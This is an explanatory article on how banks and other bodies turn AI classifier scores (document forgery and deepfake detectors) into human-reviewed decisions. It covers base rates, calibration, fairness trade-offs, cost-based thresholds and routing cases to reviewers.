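# Human review of AI classifier scores in high-stakes decisions, and who is accountable for the remaining error

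## From a classifier's score to a signed decision

When someone applies for a bank account online, the bank usually asks for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, and software checks whether the document is genuine. The software is a classifier, a system that assigns a case to a category, here forged or genuine. It usually does this by producing a confidence score, a number attached to its output. Suppose the score for "forged" is 0.93. A bank employee must then accept or refuse the customer, and the bank records the decision under that employee's name. Police forces, payment companies, benefits agencies and courts also ask people to turn such scores into decisions about someone's identity, money or liberty. Some of those decisions will be wrong. How many are wrong, and who is accountable for them, depends on the steps from the classifier's input to the signed decision.

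### From photograph to appeal

The classifier's input is the photograph the applicant takes with a phone. The developer built the classifier and may sell it to many customers; the deployer, here the bank, uses it in its own decisions. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines identity proofing as tying the person behind an online application to a real-life person with some degree of assurance. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, a chapter of the same guidelines, divides this into three steps. Resolution establishes which real person the applicant claims to be, validation confirms that the document is authentic and accurate, and verification confirms that the applicant is its rightful owner. A forgery classifier helps only with validation. A thief who photographs a stolen but genuine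 passport should pass the classifier's check, so the bank needs another check, such as a face comparison, to catch him.

The classifier computes a score from the image. It must be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, for a score of 0.93 to mean that 93 of every 100 such documents are forgeries. A manager at the bank has chosen a threshold score. The system raises an alert, or flag, for cases above the threshold and puts them in a queue, while applications below it go through without anyone looking at the document. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a variant with two thresholds, where software settles the cases at both ends of the scale and people see only those in between.

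The reviewer examines the classifier's output and decides the case or signs it off. NIST has two grades of reviewer: a proofing agent, who makes limited judgements such as whether a document shows signs of alteration, and a trusted referee, who has extra training to handle exceptions such as an applicant who has recently changed names. A reviewer's grade doesn't show how carefully they examine a case. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is little more than formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the uncertainty. It also cites repeated warnings that overloaded reviewers end up merely signing. Both kinds of review can leave the same signature in the bank's file, so the signature alone is weak evidence of which one took place.

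Some laws require a person at this point. Regulation 2024/1624 on money laundering (European Union, 2024) requires "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions to accept or refuse a customer. Under EU guidelines on remote onboarding, as summarised by the law firm A&O Shearman, a bank's written procedures must also indicate which steps are automated and which require a person.

Then the bank acts on the decision. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents a public dataset built from a large consumer bank's account applications and describes the harm from a mistake in each direction. A fraudster who gets in quickly exhausts the credit line or uses the account to receive illicit payments, and the bank bears the loss. If the bank refuses an honest applicant, that person goes without a service that the European Union treats as a basic right. Others may later rely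 on the decision without having seen the document, such as a second firm that accepts the customer because the bank did (NIST would call it a relying party), or an auditor or court reading the file years afterwards.

The applicant comes back into the process at the appeal. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* oblige identity services to offer redress that applicants can easily find and use. Appeals are also one of the few ways a bank can learn that it ​refused someone wrongly. As Jesus and colleagues point out, a bank discovers the true status only of applicants it accepts. If it accepts a forger, it will often find out later through a loss, but a refused applicant goes away, and the bank's records don't show whether the refusal was right. A bank that receives few appeals therefore can't conclude that it refuses few honest people.

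### The error terms, on 10,000 applications

The terms for error are easiest to define with numbers. A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with forged documents. Its classifier catches 95% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

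A false positive is a genuine document that the classifier flags, and there are 198 of these. A false negative is a forgery that it passes, and there are 5. The true positive rate is the share of forgeries that the classifier flags (95 of 100), and the false positive rate is the share of genuine documents that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Developers tend to quote these two rates, each calculated from one row of the table. The reviewer works from the first column, which holds the flagged cases, so the rate that matters for review is the positive predictive value. This is the share of flagged cases that are forgeries, and it is 95 of 293, or 32%, so about two in three people in the queue submitted a genuine document.

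The drop from 95% to 32% comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that truly belong to the category sought, which is 1% here. Genuine documents outnumber forgeries 99 to 1, so 2% of the large group outweighs 95% of the small one:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0293} \approx 0.32$$

A base rate of 1% is realistic for account fraud, though perhaps high for forged documents alone. In Jesus and colleagues' data, fraud of all kinds made up 0.85% to 1.5% of applications, depending on the month. If the share of forgeries at the invented bank varied that much, the positive predictive value would range from 29% to 42% with the same classifier.

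Laboratory tests use a very different mix of real and fake documents. *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes a US government trial of 12 document-checking systems on 1,000 real identity cards and 1,000 fakes. On that mix, the invented classifier would raise 970 flags, of which 950 (98%) would be correct. Error rates measured in such a trial may carry over to the bank if its documents and phones resemble those in the trial, but the share of correct flags does not carry over.

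Plain accuracy is even less useful. The invented classifier gets 9,797 of the 10,000 cases right, just under 98%, but a program that flagged nothing would get 99% right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of account-opening fraud with a base rate of about 1%, makes the same point about its own data. It instead measures how much fraud a model catches at a false positive rate of 5%, a ceiling that banks usually set to avoid losing customers. At that rate, a classifier would flag 495 genuine applicants at the invented bank.

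The invented classifier's 95% and 2% look fairly generous. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* covers a 2025 government test of seven systems, five of which let through more fakes than the test's threshold allowed. One that passed on this measure let through just under 5.7%, close to the invented classifier's 5%. The system that wrongly rejected the fewest genuine documents, only 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. At the invented bank, that system would flag about 86 forgeries and 59 genuine documents, so 59% of its flags would be right. Reviewers would have a shorter queue with a larger share of real forgeries, but the system would miss 14 forgeries instead of 5, so more forgers would get accounts.

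NIST's limits are looser still, allowing automated document checks to wrongly accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and wrongly reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Given 100 forgeries and 9,900 genuine documents, a system at both limits would flag 90 forgeries and 990 genuine documents, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Even when true cases are rare, most flags can be right if the false positive rate is low enough. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live facial recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were true, at a false positive rate of 0.0003%.

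The document-checking industry describes errors as false accepts and false rejects. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry standard, defines the document false accept rate as the proportion of fraudulent documents that a system confirms as genuine, and the false reject rate as the proportion of genuine documents that it denies. A false accept is a false negative if "positive" means "forged", but it is a false positive in face matching, where "positive" means "same person". Anyone comparing two suppliers' figures therefore has to check what each supplier counts as a positive.

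False positives may not be spread evenly across applicants either. According to *FiFAR* (2023), which extends the dataset by Jesus and colleagues, models trained on these applications tend to produce more false positives for customers aged 50 and over. The total of 198 could therefore hide a much higher rate for one group.

### What is left for the reviewer

The bank could have people review every application instead of using the classifier, but that would take much longer. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, assumes that a human analyst takes a median of six minutes per case, though its documentation gives no public source for this figure. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 applications would take 1,000 hours, while reviewing the 293 flags would take about 29. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*,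 make a related criticism of earlier methods for dividing cases between software and people. If one expert outperformed everyone else, those methods would send that expert every case, which no real team could manage. They also object that much of this research treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly, although in fraud work a missed fraud and a refused customer carry different costs.

The 5 forgeries below the threshold never reach a reviewer, so even a good reviewer can't catch them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues more generally that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, so appointing competent people isn't enough.

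For the cases that do arrive, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes counting four outcomes. At the invented bank they would look like this:

- The reviewer corrects a machine error, for instance by clearing one of the 198 genuine documents.
- The reviewer accepts a machine error and refuses an honest applicant.
- The reviewer overturns a correct output and lets one of the 95 flagged forgeries through.
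- The reviewer can't tell and passes the case to someone more senior.

Residual error is the set of wrong decisions that remain after the classifier and the human review. It consists of machine errors that reviewers accepted, correct outputs that they overturned, the senior colleague's mistakes, and forgeries that nobody saw. Muric and Minton assume a perfect reviewer in their calculations, which leaves only the errors that the software makes on its own. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it misses, despite contrary information. A reviewer with this tendency would refuse more of the 198 than the documents justify.

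Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and, if it was wrong, to bear the consequences or make good the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this duty does not pass to the employee who signs the decision. It describes human oversight as a control that the deployer must put in place, and argues that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation the organisation remains accountable even when a reviewer has approved every case. In the book's example, a person approved account freezes while reviewing three hundred proposals a day, and the book treats those approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It also acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between those who deploy an AI agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

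### Identity checks, fraud review and legal evidence

The same chain takes minutes in some settings and years in others. In an identity check, a trained employee of the bank or its supplier usually decides within minutes or days. The organisation can often correct a wrong refusal by looking at a second document, but it can't easily recover what a forger has already taken. In fraud review, an analyst works through a queue of pending payments or benefits. A wrongly blocked payment can still go out late, but money that has reached a fraudster may be unrecoverable. With legal evidence, a forensic examiner or police operator reviews the output first, and investigators, lawyers and a judge or jury then rely on it over months or years. An appeal can overturn the verdict but can't give back time spent in custody.

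## What a confidence score means and when it misleads

A reviewer who opens one of the hypothetical bank's 293 flagged applications might see "confidence: 93%" next to the photograph. That figure could be one of several kinds of number, and the reviewer needs to know which before drawing a conclusion from it.

### Similarity scores, raw outputs, probabilities and risk bands

A face-matching system turns each photograph into a numerical template and computes a score for how similar two templates are. A reviewer can use these scores to tell which of two pairs of faces is more alike under the same algorithm, but scores from two suppliers' algorithms aren't comparable. The score also isn't the probability that both photographs show the same person. According to POST, some British police systems disregard any similarity score below 0.6. The Metropolitan Police alerts described earlier were generated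 at that threshold and were nearly all true, so a threshold of 0.6 doesn't mean that the police accept a 40% chance of error. The share of true alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

A forgery classifier usually contains a neural network that outputs a logit, a number of any size, positive or negative. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the logit $z$ to a number between 0 and 1, so a logit of 2.59 becomes 0.93. The sigmoid would give a number in that range even if the developer had trained the network on only ten documents, so a score of 0.93 may not mean a 93% chance of forgery. A reviewer can use raw scores like this to rank documents by how suspicious they are, but not for much else.

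A reviewer can take a calibrated probability at face value, as long as the documents resemble those the developer used to check the calibration and contain the same share of forgeries.

A risk band such as "high risk" replaces the score with a label, so the reviewer can tell only that the score fell between two cut-offs that someone chose. If the bank labelled all 293 flags "high risk", 32% of that band would be forgeries, but the probability that a particular document is forged could be much higher or lower.

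### Measuring and repairing calibration

Let $S$ be the score for "forged" and let $Y$ be 1 if the document really is forged. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every score $s$,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses a slightly different definition, based on whether the predicted category is correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Under this definition, a document that scores 0.1 for "forged" is predicted "genuine" with confidence 0.9. A reviewer who sees "90% confidence" therefore has to check which category it refers to.

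No test has enough cases to check every possible score, so developers put cases with similar scores into groups, or bins. Suppose the developer of the bank's classifier tested it on 10,000 documents, half of them forged. With only three bins, the reliability table might look like this:

| Average score | Documents | Forged | Share forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,293 | 4,250 | 99.0% |
| 0.90 | 557 | 500 | 89.8% |
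| 0.05 | 5,150 | 250 | 4.9% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises such a table in one number. It is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \,\bigl|\, \text{share forged}_m - \text{average score}_m \,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of cases and $M$ is the number of bins. For the table above, ECE is about 0.001, so the scores are almost perfectly calibrated on this test set.

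Many networks are much less well calibrated before correction. Guo and colleagues typically found an expected calibration error between 4% and 10% on image and text tasks, and 16.5% for one 110-layer image network. They suggest that networks become overconfident because, even after classifying nearly all their training examples correctly, they can still improve their training objective by making their predictions more confident.

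Developers can correct the scores afterwards, using labelled cases that they kept out of training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, $T$, chosen to fit those cases best. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.93 falls to 0.78. Platt scaling replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$, so it can also move all the scores up or down together. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It fits a step function in which the height of each step is the share of positives among the cases on it. This is more flexible, but if the bank has few confirmed forgeries, each step may be based on only a handful of cases. For the 110-layer network, Guo and colleagues reduced ECE to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression.

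None of this makes the classifier better at telling forgeries from genuine documents. A program that scored each of the bank's 10,000 applications at 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of them are forged, but useless for finding the forgeries.

### Correcting for the base rate

The reliability table comes from a test set in which half the documents were forged. At the bank, only 1 in 100 documents is forged, so the same scores correspond to a much lower probability of forgery there.

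The correction is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. In the test set the odds of forgery were even before the classifier looked at anything, so the factor of 9 comes entirely from the document. (Forensic scientists call this factor a likelihood ratio.) At the bank the odds start at 1 to 99:

$$\text{odds at the bank} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{starting odds at the bank}}{\text{starting odds in the test}} = 9 \times \frac{1/99}{1} = \frac{1}{11}$$

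Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of 1 in 12, or about 8%. A score of 0.93 from the same classifier becomes about 12%. The bank's own reliability table would look like this:

| Average score | Applications | Forged | Share forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 170 | 85 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 123 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 9,707 | 5 | 0.05% |

The first two rows are the 293 flags. The classifier is as good as before, but a reviewer who took the 0.90 scores at face value would expect about 111 forgeries in the second row, and there are only 10. That is 8% of the row, eight times the rate among all applicants, so these documents are worth a second look, but it isn't enough to justify refusing someone.

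ECE can easily hide this problem. It is a seemingly tolerable 0.066 over all 10,000 applications because 97% of them are in the bottom row, where the gap between score and outcome is small. Among the 293 cases that reviewers see, the average gap is 0.63. A bank should therefore ask for calibration figures on flagged cases at its own base rate.

The correction subtracts 4.6 from every logit. Platt scaling can make this change by itself if fitted to the bank's own cases, but temperature scaling can't, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the base rate. Fitting to live cases is hard because 1,000 randomly chosen applications would contain only about 10 forgeries, and someone would have to determine whether each of the 1,000 was forged.

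The bank also has to know its base rate. If the share of forgeries moved between 0.85% and 1.5%, as monthly fraud did in the bank data described earlier, a score of 0.9 would mean a 7% to 12% chance of forgery. The correction also assumes that the bank's forged and genuine documents resemble the forged and genuine documents in the test, respectively. If forgers change their methods, that assumption fails and adjusting for the base rate won't correct the score.

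### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Deepfakes, images or recordings generated or altered with AI, are probably the best-studied case of that failure. A detector learns whatever separates fake from genuine in its training data, which may be traces left by particular generation software, and newer software may leave different traces. The detector will still produce a logit, and the sigmoid will still turn it into a number between 0 and 1, so the reviewer's screen may look the same. Guo and colleagues' repairs assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

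Most tests of detectors report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A low AUC is a more serious problem than poor calibration, because the usual ways of correcting calibration keep cases in the same order and so can't raise AUC.

In *SoK* (2024), a study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, Le, Kim and colleagues tested 16 published deepfake video detectors. They made 196 face-swap and similar videos with seven known tools and mixed them with 54 genuine ones. On this set, the two best detectors averaged AUCs of about 98%. On clips from Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok, 1,383 of them manipulated and 513 genuine, no detector got above 70%. Some still had F1 scores above 84%. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the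 share of flags that are correct, and because 73% of the clips were fake, a program that called every clip fake would also have scored 84%. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025) concludes that none of the 16 could reliably identify real-world deepfakes.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested deepfake detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024, on social media or through the detection site TrueMedia.org. Open-source detectors' AUC was on average 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the datasets in their original publications. The best open-source video detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The best commercial products did better, with an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images.

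These results probably overstate how badly detectors do on everyday material, since people often submitted items because they couldn't judge them by eye. But the commercial audio result may be too favourable, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio. Chandra and colleagues also say the products fall short of human forensic analysts, whom they put at 90% or better. They inferred that figure from how often their own labellers disagreed and didn't test analysts separately.

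Training on recent material recovers much of the loss. When Chandra and colleagues retrained the detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest, the best audio detector's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.92. Better tuning also helps. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised the accuracy of one of the simple image methods that had done badly on this benchmark from 63% to 81%, about level with the best commercial product.

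Other tests from 2025 found similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used more than 500,000 deepfake images, created partly with identity checks in mind. Fewer than half the detectors tested exceeded an AUC of 60%. Ordinary JPEG compression could make them significantly worse, which matters to a bank that receives compressed phone photographs. The study's code is hosted by Sumsub, an identity-check company with a commercial interest in showing that the problem is hard. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on video, and paid tools generally did better than free ones.

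Newer detectors still perform worse on images that have circulated online than on older benchmarks. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten specialised visual detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from online circulation, many used as evidence for false claims, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs passed, ranged from 50% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%. One detector that averaged 95% on eight older benchmarks scored 61%. AUC, which measures how well scores separate fakes from genuine photographs across all thresholds, also fell for all ten, so a better threshold alone wouldn't have restored their benchmark performance.

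Yu and colleagues asked general-purpose AI models for a verdict and a short reason. These models did better, averaging 73%. The best, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged under 2% of the photographs. Some of the models' success came from clues around the picture or from knowledge of the news. When Yu and colleagues cropped out surrounding text and watermarks, the models' detection rate on the affected fakes fell by an average of 13 percentage points. A photograph of a passport offers fewer such clues, so the 73% may not carry over to document checks.

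Small edits to a genuine photograph were especially hard to spot, and many document forgeries are edits of this kind. In one case, someone reportedly used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems in the study both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

### When recalibration works

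*AIGI-26* (2026) points out that benchmarks go out of date because their scores reflect the generators that existed when the dataset was built. But a generator's age only partly explains a detector's accuracy on its images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested the detector B-Free at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy fell from 98.9% on images from the early generator Stable Diffusion 1.3 to 60.2% on GPT-Image-1.5, but rose to 72.1% on the later GPT-Image-2.

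*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about calibration. Biswas fitted a correction on familiar data and applied it to unfamiliar generators. The worse the detector separated a generator's fakes from genuine material (measured by AUC), the higher the calibration error (ECE), with a correlation of −0.98 between AUC and ECE. After allowing for separation, the generator's release date had no clear additional effect. Recalibrating with labelled examples from the new generator brought ECE down to between 0.008 and 0.06 in all 61 configurations tested, including some where the detector ranked fakes no better than guessing. In those cases the recalibrated scores are well calibrated but nearly constant, like the scores from the program that gives every applicant 0.01.

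Good calibration on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that a detector will be well calibrated on new forgeries. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (2026) reports a low expected calibration error (0.014) for its own detector on an established academic dataset. But in a comparison of 95 detectors with 200 human raters, cited by Biswas, the detectors' confidence was poorly calibrated and a weak guide to whether they were right.

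Correcting a detector's scores requires labelled cases, which are scarce when a new kind of forgery first appears. Biswas proposes monitoring how undecided the detector's scores are across a batch of cases, which requires no labels. In his experiments, this identified the generators with high calibration error almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). The signal is promising, but the evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested three detectors, so a bank would want to test it on its own documents before relying on it.

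### Calibration across groups

A score can be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Suppose half of the bank's 170 highest-scoring applications are forged, and the bank has corrected their scores to 50%. Of these applications, 120 came with domestic documents, 75 of them forged (63%), and 50 came with foreign documents, 10 of them forged (20%). The reviewer sees 50% on every case, which makes honest holders of foreign documents look much more suspicious than they should. A reliability table for all applicants can't show this difference, so the bank needs a separate table for each group.

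Small groups make such tables unreliable, and software errors can too. Biswas first reported calibration gaps between demographic groups, then traced them to a flaw in how his ECE calculation handled tied scores. After correcting it, he found no statistically significant gaps, but the data covered only 70 people, so smaller gaps could have gone undetected.

Even with perfect measurement, the bank can't generally have everything it might call fair. Suppose half its applicants are under 50 and half are older, with 80 forgeries in the younger group and 20 in the older. The classifier has its usual error rates in both groups:

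| Group | Applications | Forged | Forgeries flagged | Genuine flagged | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 5,000 | 80 | 76 | 98 | 44% |
| 50 and over | 5,000 | 20 | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The same flag means a 44% chance of forgery for a younger applicant and a 16% chance for an older one. For a flag to mean the same chance of forgery in both groups, the bank would have to give the groups different error rates.

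*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general version of this for scores. It asks for calibration within each group, the same average score for truly positive people in both groups, and the same average score for truly negative people in both. Call the average score of negatives $x$ and that of positives $y$, and let $p$ be a group's base rate. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of positives in the group, so

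$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

Both groups need the same $x$ and $y$. If their base rates differ, the only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which means the classifier never makes a mistake. Any real classifier must therefore fail to meet at least one of the conditions when base rates differ.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) replies that scores can be calibrated while the classifications have equal error rates, and applies this approach to COMPAS, a US tool for assessing the risk that defendants will reoffend. The invented bank could do the same by keeping its flags unchanged and showing reviewers a probability of 44% for younger applicants and 16% for older ones. The flags would have equal error rates and the displayed probabilities would be calibrated.

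This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the average scores still differ. Honest younger applicants would score, on average, almost three times as high as honest older ones. If reviewers refuse more people at higher scores, honest younger applicants would be refused an account more often than honest older ones, even though the classifier flagged both groups at the same rate.

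## Setting thresholds and choosing which cases people review

Even with a calibrated probability of forgery for every application, the bank has to decide how high that probability must be before it refuses someone, and which applications a person should review. Both decisions depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The cost of each mistake

Let $p$ be the probability that a document is forged, $a$ the cost of accepting a forgery and $b$ the cost of refusing a genuine document. If the bank accepts the application, its expected cost is $ap$. If it refuses, its expected cost is $b(1-p)$. Refusing is cheaper when $b(1-p) < ap$, which rearranges to

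$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose accepting a forgery costs 2,000 and the bank puts the cost of refusing a genuine customer at 50. The threshold for refusal is then 50/2,050, or 2.4%, so the bank would refuse some people who are 97% likely to be honest. If it puts the cost of a wrong refusal at 1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 33%. A threshold of 50%, a common default, is right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

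Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so managers who dislike putting a price on a refused customer can instead decide how many honest people they would turn away to keep out one forger. An answer of 40 corresponds to the 2.4% threshold.

The formula works only with scores corrected for the bank's own base rate. If the bank applied the 33% threshold to raw scores, it would refuse all 123 applicants who scored around 0.90, although only 8% of them submitted forgeries.

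### Review as a third option

The bank can also pay someone to look at the document. Suppose a review costs 10, and the reviewer passes 10% of forgeries and refuses 20% of genuine documents. The expected cost of sending a case to review is the cost of the review itself plus the cost of the reviewer's mistakes:

$$10 + 0.1 \times 2{,}000\,p + 0.2 \times b\,(1-p)$$

With $b = 50$, review costs $20 + 190p$. Accepting without review costs $2{,}000p$, which is less than review when $p$ is below 1.1%. Refusing without review costs $50(1-p)$, which is less than review when $p$ is above 12.5%. Between those two thresholds, review is the cheapest option.

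With $b = 1{,}000$, a review costs 210 whatever the value of $p$, and the thresholds move to 10.5% and 79%. In general, if a review costs $r$ and the reviewer passes a share $m$ of forgeries and refuses a share $w$ of genuine documents, the thresholds are

$$p_{\text{lower}} = \frac{r + wb}{(1-m)a + wb} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{upper}} = \frac{(1-w)b - r}{ma + (1-w)b}$$

The two prices give the invented bank quite different policies:

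| Applications | Chance of forgery | If a wrong refusal costs 50 | If a wrong refusal costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 50% | Refuse | Review |
| 123 | 8% | Review | Accept |
| 9,707 | 0.05% | Accept | Accept |

Both columns use the same classifier and reviewers, but no application is reviewed in both. At a price of 50, the bank would refuse about 108 honest applicants, 85 of them without human review, and accept 6 forgers. At a price of 1,000, it would refuse 17 honest applicants and accept 23 or 24 forgers.

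So the threshold depends heavily on whose losses the bank counts. The figure of 50 might be the profit it expects from an average customer. The applicant's loss could easily be closer to 1,000 if, say, an employer can't pay them for a few weeks. A bank that counts only its own losses will refuse more people and consider that policy efficient.

Counting everyone's losses doesn't always favour the applicant, though. Forgers may use their accounts to receive money stolen from other people, and those victims' losses aren't in the 2,000 either. If including them raised the cost of an accepted forgery to 10,000, and a wrong refusal still cost 1,000, review would be cheapest between 2.3% and 44%. The bank would again refuse the 170 applications without review and send the 123 to a person. The EU's requirement of meaningful human intervention might forbid those unreviewed refusals, whatever the costs.

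The thresholds also depend on how accurate the reviewers are. If a wrong refusal costs 50, a perfect reviewer would be worth using for documents with a 0.5%–80% chance of being forged, so both flagged groups would go to review. If reviewers wrongly refused half of the genuine documents instead of 20%, the range would shrink to 1.9%–6.7%, and neither group would go to review. A bank therefore needs to measure its reviewers' error rates before it sets its thresholds. The formulas also assume those rates are the same for every document, which is probably optimistic because documents that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for people.

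### A fixed number of reviews

A team can often review only so many cases a day. Muric and Minton's method therefore fixes the maximum number of cases sent to review and searches for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within that limit.

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the reviewer is always right, the team should start with the cases where $p$ is closest to 0.5 and work outwards until it runs out of time. Software that picks the more likely category is wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller, so the risk that a review removes is greatest at $p = 0.5$. At the invented bank, a team with time for 170 reviews would take the 170 applications with a 50% chance of forgery.

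Muric and Minton leave for later work the possibility that organisations could weight the two mistakes differently. The formulas above show what would change if they did. A review saves the most at the single threshold, $b/(a+b)$, where accepting and refusing are equally costly. This threshold is 33% when a wrong refusal costs 1,000. A bank with too few reviewers can raise the cost of a review in the formulas until the queue is short enough. For example, raising it from 10 to 100 narrows the range of scores sent for review from 10.5–79% to 15–70%.

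The range of scores to review also depends on the performance measure. Many developers tune their systems to F1. As Muric and Minton note, the threshold that maximises F1 for a calibrated classifier is never above 0.5, so the cases most worth reviewing under F1 may not be centred on 0.5.

A more serious weakness is that their formal objective counts the true positives that software and reviewers find together but doesn't penalise false positives. A bank could maximise it by automatically refusing every applicant, without any reviews. Their simulations avoid this by keeping the upper threshold at 0.5 or higher and by also reporting F1 and precision (another name for positive predictive value).

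These simulations drew 10,000 scores at a time from three invented distributions and tried 900 pairs of thresholds, repeating each pair 100 times. When high and low scores were equally common, the best F1 possible with 20% of cases reviewed was about 0.93. Further review helped less and less. A small amount of review raised precision sharply, but the share of true cases found rose more slowly as review increased.

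The diminishing returns probably apply widely, because a team that reviews the most uncertain cases first is left with progressively easier ones. The 20% figure applies much less widely. About a third of cases are positive even in the simulated distribution with the fewest positives, compared with 1% at the invented bank. Reviewing 20% of applications there would mean 2,000 reviews instead of 293. The simulations also assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated and that reviewers make no mistakes.

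### Routing by who is likely to be right

A selective classifier decides some cases and abstains on the rest. It combines a predictor, which assigns a category, with a selection function, which determines whether to use the prediction. Muric and Minton trace this definition to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. The simplest selection function uses the classifier's own confidence score, which works quite well even for deep neural networks, according to Muric and Minton's summary of earlier research.

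Unlike selective classification, learning to defer takes into account whether the person who receives a case would do better than the software. The developer trains the system on past cases that include the reviewers' decisions, so it learns where both people and the software tend to go wrong. It then sends a case to a person only if the expected loss from that person's mistakes, plus the expense of the review, is lower than the expected loss from the software's mistakes.

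Suppose two documents each have a 30% chance of being forged, a wrong refusal costs 1,000 and a wrong acceptance costs 2,000. The first is a domestic passport, on which the ordinary reviewer has the usual error rates. It should go to the reviewer, because review has an expected cost of 210, compared with 600 for accepting it automatically and 700 for refusing it. The second is a foreign driving licence of a type the reviewer has rarely seen, and on these the reviewer passes half the forgeries and refuses 60% of the genuine ones. Review would cost 10 + 300 + 420 = 730, which is more than accepting it automatically. A selective classifier would treat the two documents alike because their probabilities are the same, while a system that had learned to defer would send only the passport to this reviewer.

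The answer changes again if a specialist is available. Suppose the specialist also costs 10 per review. They pass 5% of forged passports and refuse 10% of genuine ones, and on the foreign licences they have the ordinary reviewer's usual error rates. The specialist's review would then cost 110 for the passport and 210 for the licence. With time for both, the specialist should review both. With time for only one, they should take the licence, even though they are better at passports. Reviewing the licence saves 390 compared with accepting it automatically, while taking the passport from the ordinary reviewer saves only 100.

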